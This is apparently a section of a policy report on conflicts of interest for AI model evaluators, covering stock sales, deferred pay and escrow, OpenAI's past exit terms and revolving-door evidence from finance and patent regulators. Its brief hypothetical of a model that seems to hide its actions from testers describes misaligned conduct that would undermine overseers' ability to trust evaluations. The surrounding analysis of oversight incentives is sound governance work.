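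4. She pays no federal tax on the gain until she sells the new investment, which keeps the original purchase price of the old one for tax purposes.

The certificate is not available to "special government employees", temporary staff expected to serve no more than 130 days in a year. Agencies often use this status to bring in outside experts, so the restriction could exclude some of the AI specialists who most need to sell.

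### Tax on a $2 million holding

The evaluator's gain is $1.8 million. The top federal rate on gains from assets held for more than a year is 20 per cent, and people with high incomes pay another 3.8 per cent on investment income. At those rates she would owe $428,400. If she lived in California, which taxes gains as ordinary income at up to 13.3 per cent, she would owe up to $239,400 more.

The table compares selling with and without a certificate. It assumes that she puts the proceeds into a fund that grows 5 per cent a year, sells the fund after ten years and pays only federal tax.

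| | No certificate | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on selling the shares | $428,400 | $0 |
| Amount invested in the fund | $1,571,600 | $2,000,000 |
| Value of the fund after ten years | $2,560,000 | $3,258,000 |
| Tax on selling the fund | $235,000 | $728,000 |
| Left after tax | $2,325,000 | $2,530,000 |

The certificate leaves her $205,000 better off after ten years, which is worth about $126,000 today at the same 5 per cent rate. The $126,000 is a much better measure of the cost of a forced sale than the full $428,400, because she would have owed tax on the gain whenever she sold.

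An evaluator who works for a company or a nonprofit cannot get a certificate, so someone has to bear the cost of the tax. If the company reimbursed the whole tax bill, it would be giving her a large gift. The reimbursement would also be taxed as income, at up to 37 per cent, so the company would have to pay $680,000 for her to keep $428,400. It would be fairer for the company to cover only the cost of paying the tax early when it imposes the rule on existing staff. In this example, that is about $126,000 plus the tax on the payment. New recruits can consider the cost before they accept the job.

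Evaluators who sell their shares may complain more about missing later gains in the share price than about the tax. The company should not compensate them for missed gains, because a payment that grew with the share price would recreate the stake they had sold.

When the overseer is an outside evaluator, the AI company should not pay at all, because the payment would create a new financial tie. Her own employer or a pooled fund could pay instead. Congress could also extend the certificate to licensed evaluators. Taxpayers would then bear the cost of the tax delay, which seems reasonable for people doing work that the law requires.

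### When the shares are hard to sell

Employees often cannot sell at once. Under Anthropic's staged limits on staff sales, if the price did not change, an evaluator with $2 million of stock at the listing would still have $1.8 million after the first permitted sale and $1.1 million after the second. A company preparing to list could ask the banks managing the sale to exempt its risk staff from these limits. Risk staff hold a small proportion of the shares, so the exemption would have little effect on the price.

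Insider-trading law can also restrict sales once the shares are listed. An evaluator often knows about test results that investors haven't seen, and she may break the law if she sells while those results could move the price. American rules let her sell through a broker under fixed instructions that she gave when she had no such information. She must wait at least 30 days before the first sale, or at least 90 if she is a director or senior officer. She should give the instructions before she starts the job, because she may rarely be without such information afterwards. They also protect her from suspicion if a planned sale happens to fall just before a damaging report.

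Private shares have no public market, and Brundage and colleagues note that former employees may struggle to sell them at short notice. They may have to wait until the company arranges a sale to investors, as OpenAI did in October 2025. The company could instead buy the shares itself at the price investors last paid. It should agree to this before the overseer starts work, so that she doesn't have to negotiate with the company while judging its models. Until the sale is complete, she should step aside from the most important decisions if someone else can make them.

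### Rivals, suppliers and broad funds

An overseer who owns shares in a competitor may gain from a delay at the company she oversees. Suppose she owns $2 million of shares in the company she oversees and $1 million in the competitor, and that a delay would lower the first share price by 10 per cent and raise the second by 4 per cent as customers switch. The delay would cost her $200,000 on the first holding and earn her $40,000 on the second, a net loss of $160,000. If she sold only her shares in the company she oversees, she would stand to gain $40,000 by recommending the delay.

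The same stake in a rival could also make her reluctant to report a danger that affected every company's models, since reporting it might reduce the value of the whole industry. Jacob Coxon, who kept his OpenAI equity after leaving Anthropic, was in roughly this position.

AEF-1's rule, as Kalkar and colleagues report it, covers equity only in the company under evaluation, and so does Apollo Research's. The American law for officials is broader because it applies whenever a matter would affect the official's finances, regardless of whose shares she owns. Evaluators' rules should be similarly broad and cover equity in any leading AI company.

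Suppliers are harder to classify. A company that sells computer chips to every AI developer would probably lose little from one delayed model but a lot from a general slowdown. Amazon and Alphabet supply computing to Anthropic and have also invested heavily in it, so the value of their shares depends partly on how Anthropic does. An overseer could reasonably keep a small holding in a supplier while she tests one model, but should sell it before advising on limits for the whole industry.

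Almost anyone with a pension owns some AI shares through broad funds. If an evaluator has $500,000 in a fund that keeps 2 per cent of its money in the company she oversees, her indirect stake is $10,000, and a 10 per cent fall in the company's shares would cost her $1,000. This is too little to justify excluding her. Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, leaves index and mutual funds out of its rules on staff investments. RAND's policy is stricter about funds that concentrate on one sector, and counts health researchers' holdings in healthcare funds as a possible conflict once they exceed $5,000 in total. An equivalent rule for AI overseers would allow broad funds but not funds that specialise in AI or computer chips.

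Even a broad fund leaves her somewhat exposed to decisions that affect the whole industry. If companies that depend on AI made up 35 per cent of her fund and a general pause cut their value by 10 per cent, she would lose $17,500. She could avoid this by moving her savings into government bonds, but few qualified people would accept that for a whole career, and the loss is less than a tenth of what she had at risk in her original shares.

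## Deferring pay or holding it in escrow

Suppose an evaluator has sold her shares and takes all her pay in cash. If someone finds out three years later that she hid a test result, she may have already left the job and have no more pay to lose. Deferred pay keeps some of her money at stake, because she earns it now but receives it later, and only if nobody shows that she was dishonest.

### Held-back pay as a bond

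Suppose a company replaces an evaluator's yearly stock award of $1.5 million with cash and holds back a fifth of it, $300,000, for four years. Once the arrangement has run for four years, there are always four instalments waiting, worth $1.2 million together. If hiding a dangerous result carries a 25 per cent chance of detection, and detection costs her the whole balance, the expected penalty is:

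**25% × $1.2 million = $300,000**

An overseer would not gain by accepting a favour from the company worth less than what she stands to lose from her bond. In the Becker–Stigler condition, the deterrent was the pay she had yet to earn, which shrinks as she nears the end of her term. The bond is still full-sized on her last day, but it takes time to build up and shrinks after she leaves.

| When she hides the result | Money held at that point | Expected penalty |
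|---|---|---|
| End of her first year | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| End of her second year | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Fourth year or later, if she stays | $1.2 million | $300,000 |
| Her last day in the post | $1.2 million, falling by $300,000 a year | $187,500 |

The last row assumes that detection is equally likely in each of the next four years. Detection in the first year would cost her $1.2 million, but by the fourth year she would have only one instalment left to lose. The company could restore the full $300,000 penalty by releasing nothing until four years after she leaves, but her oldest instalment would then have been held for nearly eight years.

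The bond deters only misconduct that somebody can prove. The Cato Institute likewise argues that taking back executives' deferred pay discourages misbehaviour if people can verify it afterwards. A 25 per cent chance of detection may be realistic for a deleted log or an invented test, because these leave traces, but it is probably far too high for a generous reading of an ambiguous result. If the chance were 2 per cent, the expected penalty would be $24,000.

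Bonds also suit well-paid staff better than public officials. A government tester on $150,000 a year could perhaps spare a tenth of it. After four years she would have $60,000 at stake. A 25 per cent chance of losing it would deter only favours worth less than $15,000.

If the company holds the deferred pay and decides who has been dishonest, the arrangement can do more harm than good. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that the company would treat an overseer's harsh but honest report as misconduct and keep her $1.2 million in deferred pay. Reporting honestly would then cost her an expected $180,000, a risk she would not face if the company paid her in full each year.

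She also needs the company to survive. If her finding made insolvency 5 percentage points more likely, and she would recover nothing in an insolvency, it would cost her another $60,000 in expected pay. This risk matters most at a start-up. At a rich company, deferred cash is much less likely to distort her judgement than shares are, because a 10 per cent fall in the share price takes $120,000 off $1.2 million of shares and nothing off a fixed debt that the company can easily pay. There, she would mainly worry about whether the company was still willing to pay.

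### OpenAI's former exit terms

OpenAI once used this kind of pressure on equity that its staff had already earned. In May 2024 Vox published leaked exit documents in which OpenAI told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, its form of equity at the time. According to Gizmodo, former employees could put their equity at risk by criticising the company, and some people had only a week to decide whether to sign. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes reporting that described a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI, under which even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation.

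Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Even a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would carry out the threat would have meant an expected loss of almost $200,000.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. According to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*, another executive, Jason Kwon, said in a message that the provision dated to 2019. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other executives had signed documents containing such terms, though they may not have read them closely. The provision could work without the company cancelling anyone's equity, because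 an employee who believed the threat had a reason to keep quiet.

The terms have changed a good deal since then:

- **May 2024.** OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual, as Quartz reported.
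- **June 2024.** OpenAI gave former and current staff the same limits on selling their equity. In at least two earlier sales, former staff could sell up to $2 million and current staff up to $10 million, according to Newsio (2024). The company also said it would not enforce a provision that let it force people to give up their equity at "fair market value".
- **December 2025.** OpenAI stopped requiring new staff to work for six months before any equity vested, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). A researcher who resigned in protest after four months, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, would no longer have to leave with nothing.

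These changes remove the most direct threat. But a promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than deleting it, and staff who leave still normally lose whatever has not vested. It also matters who holds deferred pay, because an overseer whose pay was held by the company would again depend on its goodwill.

### A promise, a rabbi trust or an outside escrow

In the simplest form of deferred pay, the company keeps the money, uses it in the business and owes it to the overseer. If the company refuses to pay, she has to sue, and if it becomes insolvent, she has to claim alongside the other unsecured creditors.

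In a rabbi trust, the company hands the money to a trustee, who pays the overseer on the agreed dates. The name comes from an early one that a congregation set up for its rabbi. If the trust is irrevocable, the company cannot take the money back, even if it dislikes the overseer's findings. But if the company becomes insolvent, its creditors can still claim the money.

In an escrow, an independent agent holds the money where neither the company nor its creditors can reach it. This protects the overseer best, but it usually costs more under American tax law.

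| | Promise on the books | Rabbi trust | Outside escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company simply refuse to pay? | Yes, and she must sue | No, if the trustee is independent | No |
| Can the company's creditors take the money? | Yes | Yes | No |
| When does she normally owe income tax? | When she receives the money | When she receives the money | When the money goes in |

The arrangements are taxed differently because they protect the money differently. Under the first two, she might never receive the money, so the law generally does not tax it until she does. Money in an escrow is already set aside for her alone, so it is generally taxed right away. She could postpone the tax if she had to keep working for several years to earn the money, but then she would lose it if the company dismissed her. A condition that takes the money away only for misconduct generally does not postpone the tax.

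At the top federal rate of 37 per cent, she would owe $111,000 a year in tax on $300,000 that she could not yet spend. The escrow could release enough to pay the tax, leaving $189,000 a year. Four instalments would then total $756,000, and a 25 per cent chance of losing them would be an expected penalty of $189,000. To keep the full $300,000 in escrow after tax, the company would have to pay in about $476,000 a year. For a risk team of 50, the extra $176,000 each would total $8.8 million a year, though the company can usually take its tax deduction sooner too.

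American law also requires most deferred-pay plans to fix the payment dates or events in advance. If a plan breaks these rules, the employee can owe tax immediately plus an extra 20 per cent, so a company should not improvise the terms during a dispute. Nonprofit employers, which include several of the best-known AI evaluators, face different rules. Their staff generally owe tax on deferred pay once it no longer depends on future work, even if the employer has only promised to pay it. Using an escrow therefore sacrifices less tax deferral at a nonprofit than at a company.

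The escrow should hold something unrelated to AI, such as short-term government bonds, since company shares would recreate the stake the overseer had just sold.

An outside escrow is worth the tax for the few people who sign safety findings, especially at a start-up that might fail. At a very large, solvent company, a rabbi trust with an independent trustee is a reasonable second choice, because the company's creditors are unlikely to claim the money. At either kind of company, a promise on the books depends too much on the company's goodwill.

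### Bank rules on deferral and clawback

Banks have used deferred pay on a large scale since the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators worried that a banker could collect a bonus for a profitable year and leave before the losses appeared, so they made banks hold back part of large bonuses and cancel it if problems emerged. Many regulators also required clawback, a duty to return pay already received. Clawback is harder to use because the bank has to recover money that the banker may have spent and paid tax on.

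Britain had some of the longest deferral periods. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, the maximum for higher-paid senior managers was seven years, followed by 6 to 12 months in which they had to keep any shares. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority relaxed the rules.

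The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered and let senior managers receive part of the deferred money from the first year. Banks must now defer 40 per cent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 per cent of anything above that. On a £1 million bonus, this comes to £468,000, compared with £600,000 under the old rules.

The PRA based the four-year period partly on its own analysis of how long problems took to surface. About 70 per cent of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. The PRA also wanted British banks to compete better for staff. The firms that responded mostly welcomed the change.

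If the same pattern held for AI evaluators, a four-year bond would miss 30 per cent of the concealment that was eventually discovered. The chance of detection in time would fall from 25 to 17.5 per cent, and the expected penalty from $300,000 to $210,000. But the pattern may be quite different, because millions of users could expose a hidden flaw within weeks of a launch, or the company could replace the model before anyone noticed the flaw.

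The PRA's figures show when problems surfaced, not whether deferral prevented any. Other evidence is suggestive at best. Banks whose chief executives held more of their pay as pensions and deferred cash before the 2008 crisis tended to have a lower risk of default during it, but cautious banks may have preferred to pay people that way.

The United States never completed its equivalent rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Act* describes a 2016 proposal under which mid-sized institutions would have deferred at least half of senior executives' qualifying incentive pay for three years or more. Executives could have lost pay for inappropriate risk-taking even if it had done no damage. Public Citizen, a campaign group, argued after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 that a strong rule might have prevented the failure, but that claim can't be tested because no such rule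 was in force.

Evidence from audit committees is more useful for deciding what should trigger a clawback. Lin (2012), in *Clawback provisions, equity-based compensation, and audit committees' oversight effectiveness*, compared 129 companies that voluntarily adopted clawback between 2003 and 2009 with similar companies that had not. Companies whose audit committee members held more shares and options had more restatements of accounts, weaker internal controls and more earnings management. Clawback reduced these problems only where it was triggered by bad faith, not where a restatement was enough.

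This may be because a committee that loses money whenever the accounts turn out to be wrong has a reason not to correct them. The companies chose their own clawback rules, so other differences between them could also explain the result. Still, an evaluator of AI systems who would lose $1.2 million if an earlier all-clear proved mistaken would be reluctant to reopen it when new evidence arrived.

### Why rules for executives do not suit overseers

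Economists have made a separate case for deferring pay, based on who loses when a company fails. Shareholders gain when a gamble succeeds, but creditors bear much of the loss if it ruins the firm. An executive paid in shares therefore has a reason to take risks that creditors would refuse.

In *Inside Debt*, Edmans and Liu (2011) argue that companies should pay managers partly in the firm's own debt. Companies already do this through pensions and deferred pay, which are debts the firm owes its managers. In a 2010 summary of the paper, they noted that American disclosure rules introduced in 2007 had revealed that some chief executives held more of their firm's debt than its shares. They think managers usually need a larger proportion of shares than of debt to make them work hard.

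One argument for paying managers in debt, rather than with a bonus that depends on solvency, is that debt still rewards them for preserving assets when the company is already failing. Suppose a manager is owed $1 million, and the company's remaining assets might cover either 80 or 20 per cent of its debts. If she ranks equally with other creditors, she receives $800,000 in the first case and $200,000 in the second. A bonus that disappears on bankruptcy pays nothing in either case, so it gives her no reason to preserve what is left.

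*Regulation of Executive Compensation in Financial Services* (2010), by the Squam Lake Working Group of academic economists, proposes that large financial firms hold back a fixed sum from each senior manager, for example 20 per cent of yearly pay for five years. Managers would lose the money if the firm went bankrupt or needed an extraordinary government rescue. Those who resigned would not be paid sooner, because early payment would encourage people to leave as soon as they saw trouble coming. The group rejected shares for this purpose because they align managers' interests with those of shareholders, who benefit from risks that taxpayers may end up paying for.

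Both proposals make executives more careful by giving them a stake in the firm's survival, but an overseer should not have such a stake. If she found a fault so serious that reporting it could bankrupt an AI start-up, either scheme would give her a reason to keep quiet. Like shares, deferred pay would give her no reason to prevent an accident whose costs fell entirely on outsiders.

An executive also makes the decisions that the penalty is meant to influence, whereas an overseer may warn against a launch and be overruled. If an accident followed and that alone were enough to cost her the bond, she would lose it over a decision she had opposed. She could protect herself by objecting to everything, but that would soon make her objections worthless.

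Some parts of the bank model carry over. A fixed sum is better than shares, and a payment date that stays the same after resignation leaves an overseer free to quit in protest. The Squam Lake scheme would better suit the executives who approve launches, especially if they also lost the money for hiding a serious danger. Collective punishment is worth avoiding. Bankers who share a loss have a reason to stop a reckless colleague early, but evaluators who would all lose their bonds over one person's concealment would also have a reason to help cover it up.

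### Conditions for releasing the money

The escrow agreement has to set the release conditions before the overseer starts work, and payment should be the default. The escrow agent would release each instalment on its fourth anniversary unless somebody had already filed a written claim of misconduct, so the company could not block a payment by doing nothing.

| Question | A workable rule |
|---|---|
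| Who decides? | Three people with no financial tie to the company or the overseer, chosen by an outside arbitration body |
| On what evidence? | Test logs, drafts and messages from the time, all of which the overseer can see and answer |
| Who has to prove the case? | Whoever makes the claim, with clear evidence of dishonesty or serious neglect |
| By what date? | A claim at least 60 days before release and a decision within 120 days of the claim, or the money goes to the overseer |
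| What appeal is there? | A fresh hearing before a different arbitrator if either side asks within 30 days |

These periods are suggestions, but there should be some limit. The PRA expects banks that are investigating an employee to freeze her deferred pay until they have reached a decision and told her. This sensibly stops her from collecting the money before the investigation ends, but an AI company that controlled the investigation could keep it open for years. A freeze should cover only the amount in dispute and end on the deadline, unless the overseer caused the delay.

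OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why the company should not decide whether an overseer forfeits deferred pay. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". If OpenAI had been holding $1.2 million for each researcher, under a clause forfeiting the money for a breach of trust, it could have kept $3.6 million based on its own disputed account.

Forfeited money should not go back to the company either, since it would then profit from making accusations. The agent could pay the money into a pooled fund for evaluations or to an unrelated charity named in the agreement.

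The grounds for forfeiture should be few and specific. Dishonesty would include hiding or altering a result, reporting tests that nobody ran, and taking a secret favour. Neglect would mean failing without good reason to carry out checks the overseer had agreed to in writing, such as reading the logs before signing. For a smaller lapse, she should lose only part of the balance, because a panel may hesitate to find any fault if the only penalty is losing the full $1.2 million.

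An overseer should never lose money over a warning that proves mistaken. Suppose she delays a launch for three months because a model seems to hide its actions, and a second team then traces the behaviour to a flaw in the test. The company has lost three months of sales, but she did her job. The panel should ask only whether she believed the warning and had done the agreed checks. The same applies to an honest all-clear that turns out to be wrong. If she could forfeit her bond for an honest error, the bond would have the same scoring problems as an accuracy bonus, with much more money at stake.

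The agreement should also protect her if she resigns, criticises the company or reports a danger to a regulator. Sayidali and colleagues support a US Senate bill, introduced in May 2025, that would protect AI staff who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if the company has broken no law. The bill would also bar contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration. An escrow agreement can be compatible with the bill if its panel decides only who gets the held money and the overseer can still take a retaliation claim to court.

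## Limiting the pull of future jobs

A job at an AI company can be worth more to a departing overseer than the pay she has in escrow, and nobody has to mention it while she is judging the company's models. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. The prospect of a job can influence an overseer without such an agreement, because she can see how earlier overseers' careers turned out.

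### Leniency or a display of skill

Economists make two opposite predictions about an overseer who hopes to work for the industry. She may go easy on a company so that it will want to hire her, or she may be strict to show employers that she is good at finding serious faults. Her choice should depend on what employers want from former overseers. Those who want favours and contacts will reward leniency, while those who want someone who can spot a problem before the regulator does will reward tough and skilful work.

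The choice of remedy depends on whether the prospect of an industry job does more to make overseers lenient or to make them work hard. Barring them from such jobs would remove both incentives and would also make the post less attractive to capable people.

### SEC lawyers and bank regulators

Trial lawyers at the SEC often leave for private law firms. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 of them who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. By 2011 about 58 per cent were still at the SEC, 31 per cent had joined private law firms and 11 per cent had gone elsewhere. The study measured how tough the lawyers had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

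SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in defending companies against the agency had been tougher while at the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that the new firm had defended, damages were 28 per cent higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8 per cent more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4 per cent more likely. Talent may explain some of this, since good lawyers get better results and better job offers. The pattern remained after adjustments for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving.

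The study also found some signs of leniency. A few outcomes were weaker among lawyers who later joined specialist firms if they had been based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firms employed many former SEC staff. Contacts are probably worth more in both situations. The study covers only cases in which the SEC had filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who did someone a favour by never bringing a case.

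Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 CVs of current and former American bank regulators from a networking website. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector in states and years with more of the most severe enforcement orders, and many more people joined the regulatory agencies at those times. If banks hired regulators as a reward for leniency, fewer should have left when enforcement was strict.

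Strict rules may simply make people who understand them more valuable to banks. That could create a different bias, with regulators favouring complicated rules so that they can sell their expertise later. A person who evaluates AI could likewise favour tests so elaborate that companies have to hire evaluators to pass them. Lucca and colleagues, who call their evidence "admittedly naïve", count movements across whole agencies, so their study cannot show whether a particular examiner went easy on a particular bank.

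### Credit analysts and patent examiners

In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) matched 24,406 ratings issued by 245 Moody's analysts from 2000 to 2009 to the employers who later hired those analysts. Of the analysts, 27 per cent later joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated. Kempf measured each rating's accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected it.

Banks were 78 per cent (5.5 percentage points) more likely to hire an analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above that of colleagues rating similar products. Analysts seem to have worked harder when their chance of a bank job improved. Kempf estimated from changes in banks' demand for staff, and from the departures of colleagues who had started at the same time, that a one-standard-deviation rise in that chance improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent.

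But the analysts had a reason to favour particular banks, because optimism about a bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire them. Optimism did not improve their job prospects in general. According to ProMarket, Kempf also found that analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found a similar bias in the ratings of companies that later hired the analysts who rated them. It compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company, before and during the run-up to the move. Analysts inflated ratings of their future employer by a modest amount, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but did not inflate their ratings of other companies. *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie) found that share analysts' forecasts and recommendations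 were also biased in the year before they joined a company they had covered.

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from patents. Many examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office leave to join law firms that file patent applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) analysed just over a million decisions and found that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. The office assigns applications almost at random, so examiners could not have chosen a favoured firm's easiest applications.

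Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that never hired the examiner, because an examiner who liked a firm for other reasons might both approve its applications and go to work there. Examiners who left granted more patents to firms with the same postcode as their eventual employer and to firms near the university where they had studied. Examiners tend to look for work in both places. Those who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference for firms near their old universities. The favouritism was also stronger in years when firms were hiring. Later patents cited the favoured patents 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker inventions through.

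### Why the studies disagree

These jobs differ in whether the overseer judged her future employer and in whether outsiders could tell how well she had judged it, and these differences explain much of the conflict.

| Overseer | Usual industry employer | Did she judge that employer's work? | Can outsiders check her work? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trial lawyer | Law firms that defend companies | Seldom | Yes, in court | Tougher |
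| Credit analyst | Banks and companies with rated debt | Often | Yes, after a few years | More accurate overall, but kinder to the future employer |
| Patent examiner | Law firms that file applications | Yes | Slowly | More lenient |
| Bank regulator | Banks | Yes | Partly, since bank ratings are confidential | More departures when enforcement is strict |

An SEC lawyer who wins heavy damages from a company harms the law firm she hopes to join only if the company is its client. She may even bring the firm business by frightening other companies. A patent examiner who rejects an application disappoints the firm that filed it, and other firms learn little about her ability from the rejection. Credit analysts fall between these two cases, and so do Kempf's results about them.

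Bank regulators fit the explanation less well, because they judge their future employers and much of their work is secret, yet the evidence points towards strictness. Data on individual decisions might change that conclusion. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also found that researchers' verdicts differ between agencies, so a designer should check how similar the jobs are before copying a rule from another industry.

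### What poor oversight costs a career

An overseer has less reason to be lenient if a visible failure would ruin her job prospects. *Reputation Penalties for Poor Monitoring of Executive Pay* (Ertimur, Ferri and Maber) examined what happened to outside directors at about 180 American companies implicated in a scandal over backdated options. The companies had falsely recorded options as granted on an earlier day, when the share price was lower, which gave executives a hidden profit.

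Shareholders withheld twice as many votes from directors of these companies as from directors elsewhere. Members of the committees that set executives' pay had a 17.3 per cent chance of losing their seats, compared with roughly 12.6 per cent at other companies. The chance rose to 29.4 per cent if the company had to make a large correction to its accounts.

The same directors suffered no measurable penalty on the boards of other companies, where they kept their seats and received as many votes as before. Earlier studies did find wider penalties after accounting fraud, so the result may be specific to executive pay, where directors could plausibly say they had not known. Most of the backdating happened in the late 1990s but became public only in 2006 and 2007. An AI evaluator who missed a danger in a confidential test might likewise have changed jobs twice before anyone outside the company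 found out.

### A market with few employers

AI evaluators judge the few companies most likely to hire them. Suppose four AI companies might employ an evaluator, each has an independent 30 per cent chance of making her an offer, and any of the jobs would be worth an extra $1 million to her. Her chance of at least one offer is 76 per cent. The table shows what she would lose or gain if a strict finding changed the companies' opinion of her.

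| Effect of a strict finding | Chance of at least one offer | Change in expected income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | None |
| The company she judged rules her out | 65.7% | −$103,000 |
| That company rules her out, but each of the others becomes 40% likely to make an offer | 78.4% | +$24,000 |
| All four rule her out | 0% | −$760,000 |

If an AI evaluator had 20 possible employers, losing one would cost her only about $340. An SEC lawyer is in a similar position, able to offend one company and still find work at dozens of firms. But the AI evaluator has only four possible employers, so if she offends one, her job prospects depend on how the other three react. They can react well only if they can see that her finding was right.

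When a company removes the most informative evidence from an overseer's published report, as Anthropic did with METR's, rival employers see her conclusion without most of the work behind it. The company then knows more about her ability than any other employer does, so her job prospects depend more on its opinion of her.

AI companies do want technical skill, so the prediction that evaluators will be strict must be partly right. An evaluator who discovers how a model hides its actions has shown a skill every developer needs. But an employer may value the discovery and still dislike a recommendation to delay a launch because of it. The most likely result is therefore close to what Kempf found, with evaluators investigating thoroughly but giving a possible employer the benefit of the doubt in the final judgement. Nobody has yet tested this on AI evaluators.

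### Careers that cross between companies and overseers

People already move freely among AI firms and the bodies that assess them. The letter that Korbak and colleagues wrote after OpenAI dismissed them describes their earlier careers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 before joining OpenAI, which Apollo now assesses. Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, later led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025.

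Paul Christiano has moved between even more kinds of organization. He worked at OpenAI, founded the research group from which METR grew, and later joined the American government's AI safety institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

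People who work for funders also take jobs at AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving the grantmaker after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. At Open Philanthropy, he had led research on how much was at stake in advanced AI. The grantmaker, since renamed, funds some of the outside organisations that study AI companies, so its staff can face the same pull of future jobs as an evaluator.

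None of these moves is evidence of misconduct, and some probably improved the work on both sides. Christiano's appointment suggests that open criticism of the industry need not end a career in it. But a few prominent examples cannot show what usually happens, because strict evaluators who never received an offer leave no record.

Governments have had more trouble with such moves. Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, a British government research agency, in September 2026 after taking a job at Anthropic. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards for holding both posts lasted five days and that members of Parliament asked how anyone had cleared the conflict. ARIA funds research and does not regulate AI companies, but the case shows the weakness of approving two conflicting roles and hoping to manage them.

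Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump administration officials in 2026, one of them to its board, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), by the Chinese news service 财联社. OpenAI has also recruited former officials. Whatever the companies' reasons for these appointments, a government tester who reads this news can reasonably conclude that experience in Washington helps people get jobs at AI companies.

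### Cooling-off periods and what they change

Many American cooling-off rules restrict former officials' contact with their old agency but leave them free to take the new job. According to Public Citizen's *Slowing the Federal Revolving Door*, senior officials may not lobby their former agencies for one year, and very senior ones may not lobby the executive branch for two. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of its clients for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* noted that he could still advise colleagues and clients behind the scenes. Such a rule protects the agency from lobbying by its former officials, but does little to reduce the pull of a future job on officials still in office.

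Federal law is stricter for some bank examiners, and its rule is the better model for AI overseers. Lucca and colleagues describe a one-year ban on taking any pay, whether as an employee, officer, director or consultant, from a bank the examiner used to supervise.

Even a temporary ban on taking a job at the company may only postpone the reward. Suppose the job would pay an evaluator an extra $250,000 a year for four years, and a strict finding would make her 10 percentage points less likely to get it. The finding would then reduce her expected pay by $100,000. If she plans to retire four years after leaving her post, a two-year ban halves the job's value and reduces that expected loss to $50,000. If she can start two years later and still work for four, the expected loss hardly changes unless the company no longer wants to hire her by then, which is possible because AI changes quickly.

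The limited evidence on conduct is mildly encouraging. Federal employees face a one-year restriction on contacting their former agency only if their basic pay reached a certain threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used payroll records of 22 million federal employees and found that unusually many people at 35 agencies earned just under that threshold. It estimates that 31 per cent of staff at these agencies responded to the rule, accepting about $11,000 less pay to avoid it. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

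Those agencies also issued fewer and less costly rules, which might mean that their staff were going easy on future employers. The agencies differ in other ways, though, and a light rule is not necessarily a bad one. In the study's model, abolishing the one-year restriction would raise recruitment by 0.1 per cent and leniency by 1.3 per cent. Both effects are small, as expected from such a mild restriction. The clustering also shows why a rule should apply to everyone who signs safety findings, whatever they earn, so that nobody can escape it by turning down a raise.

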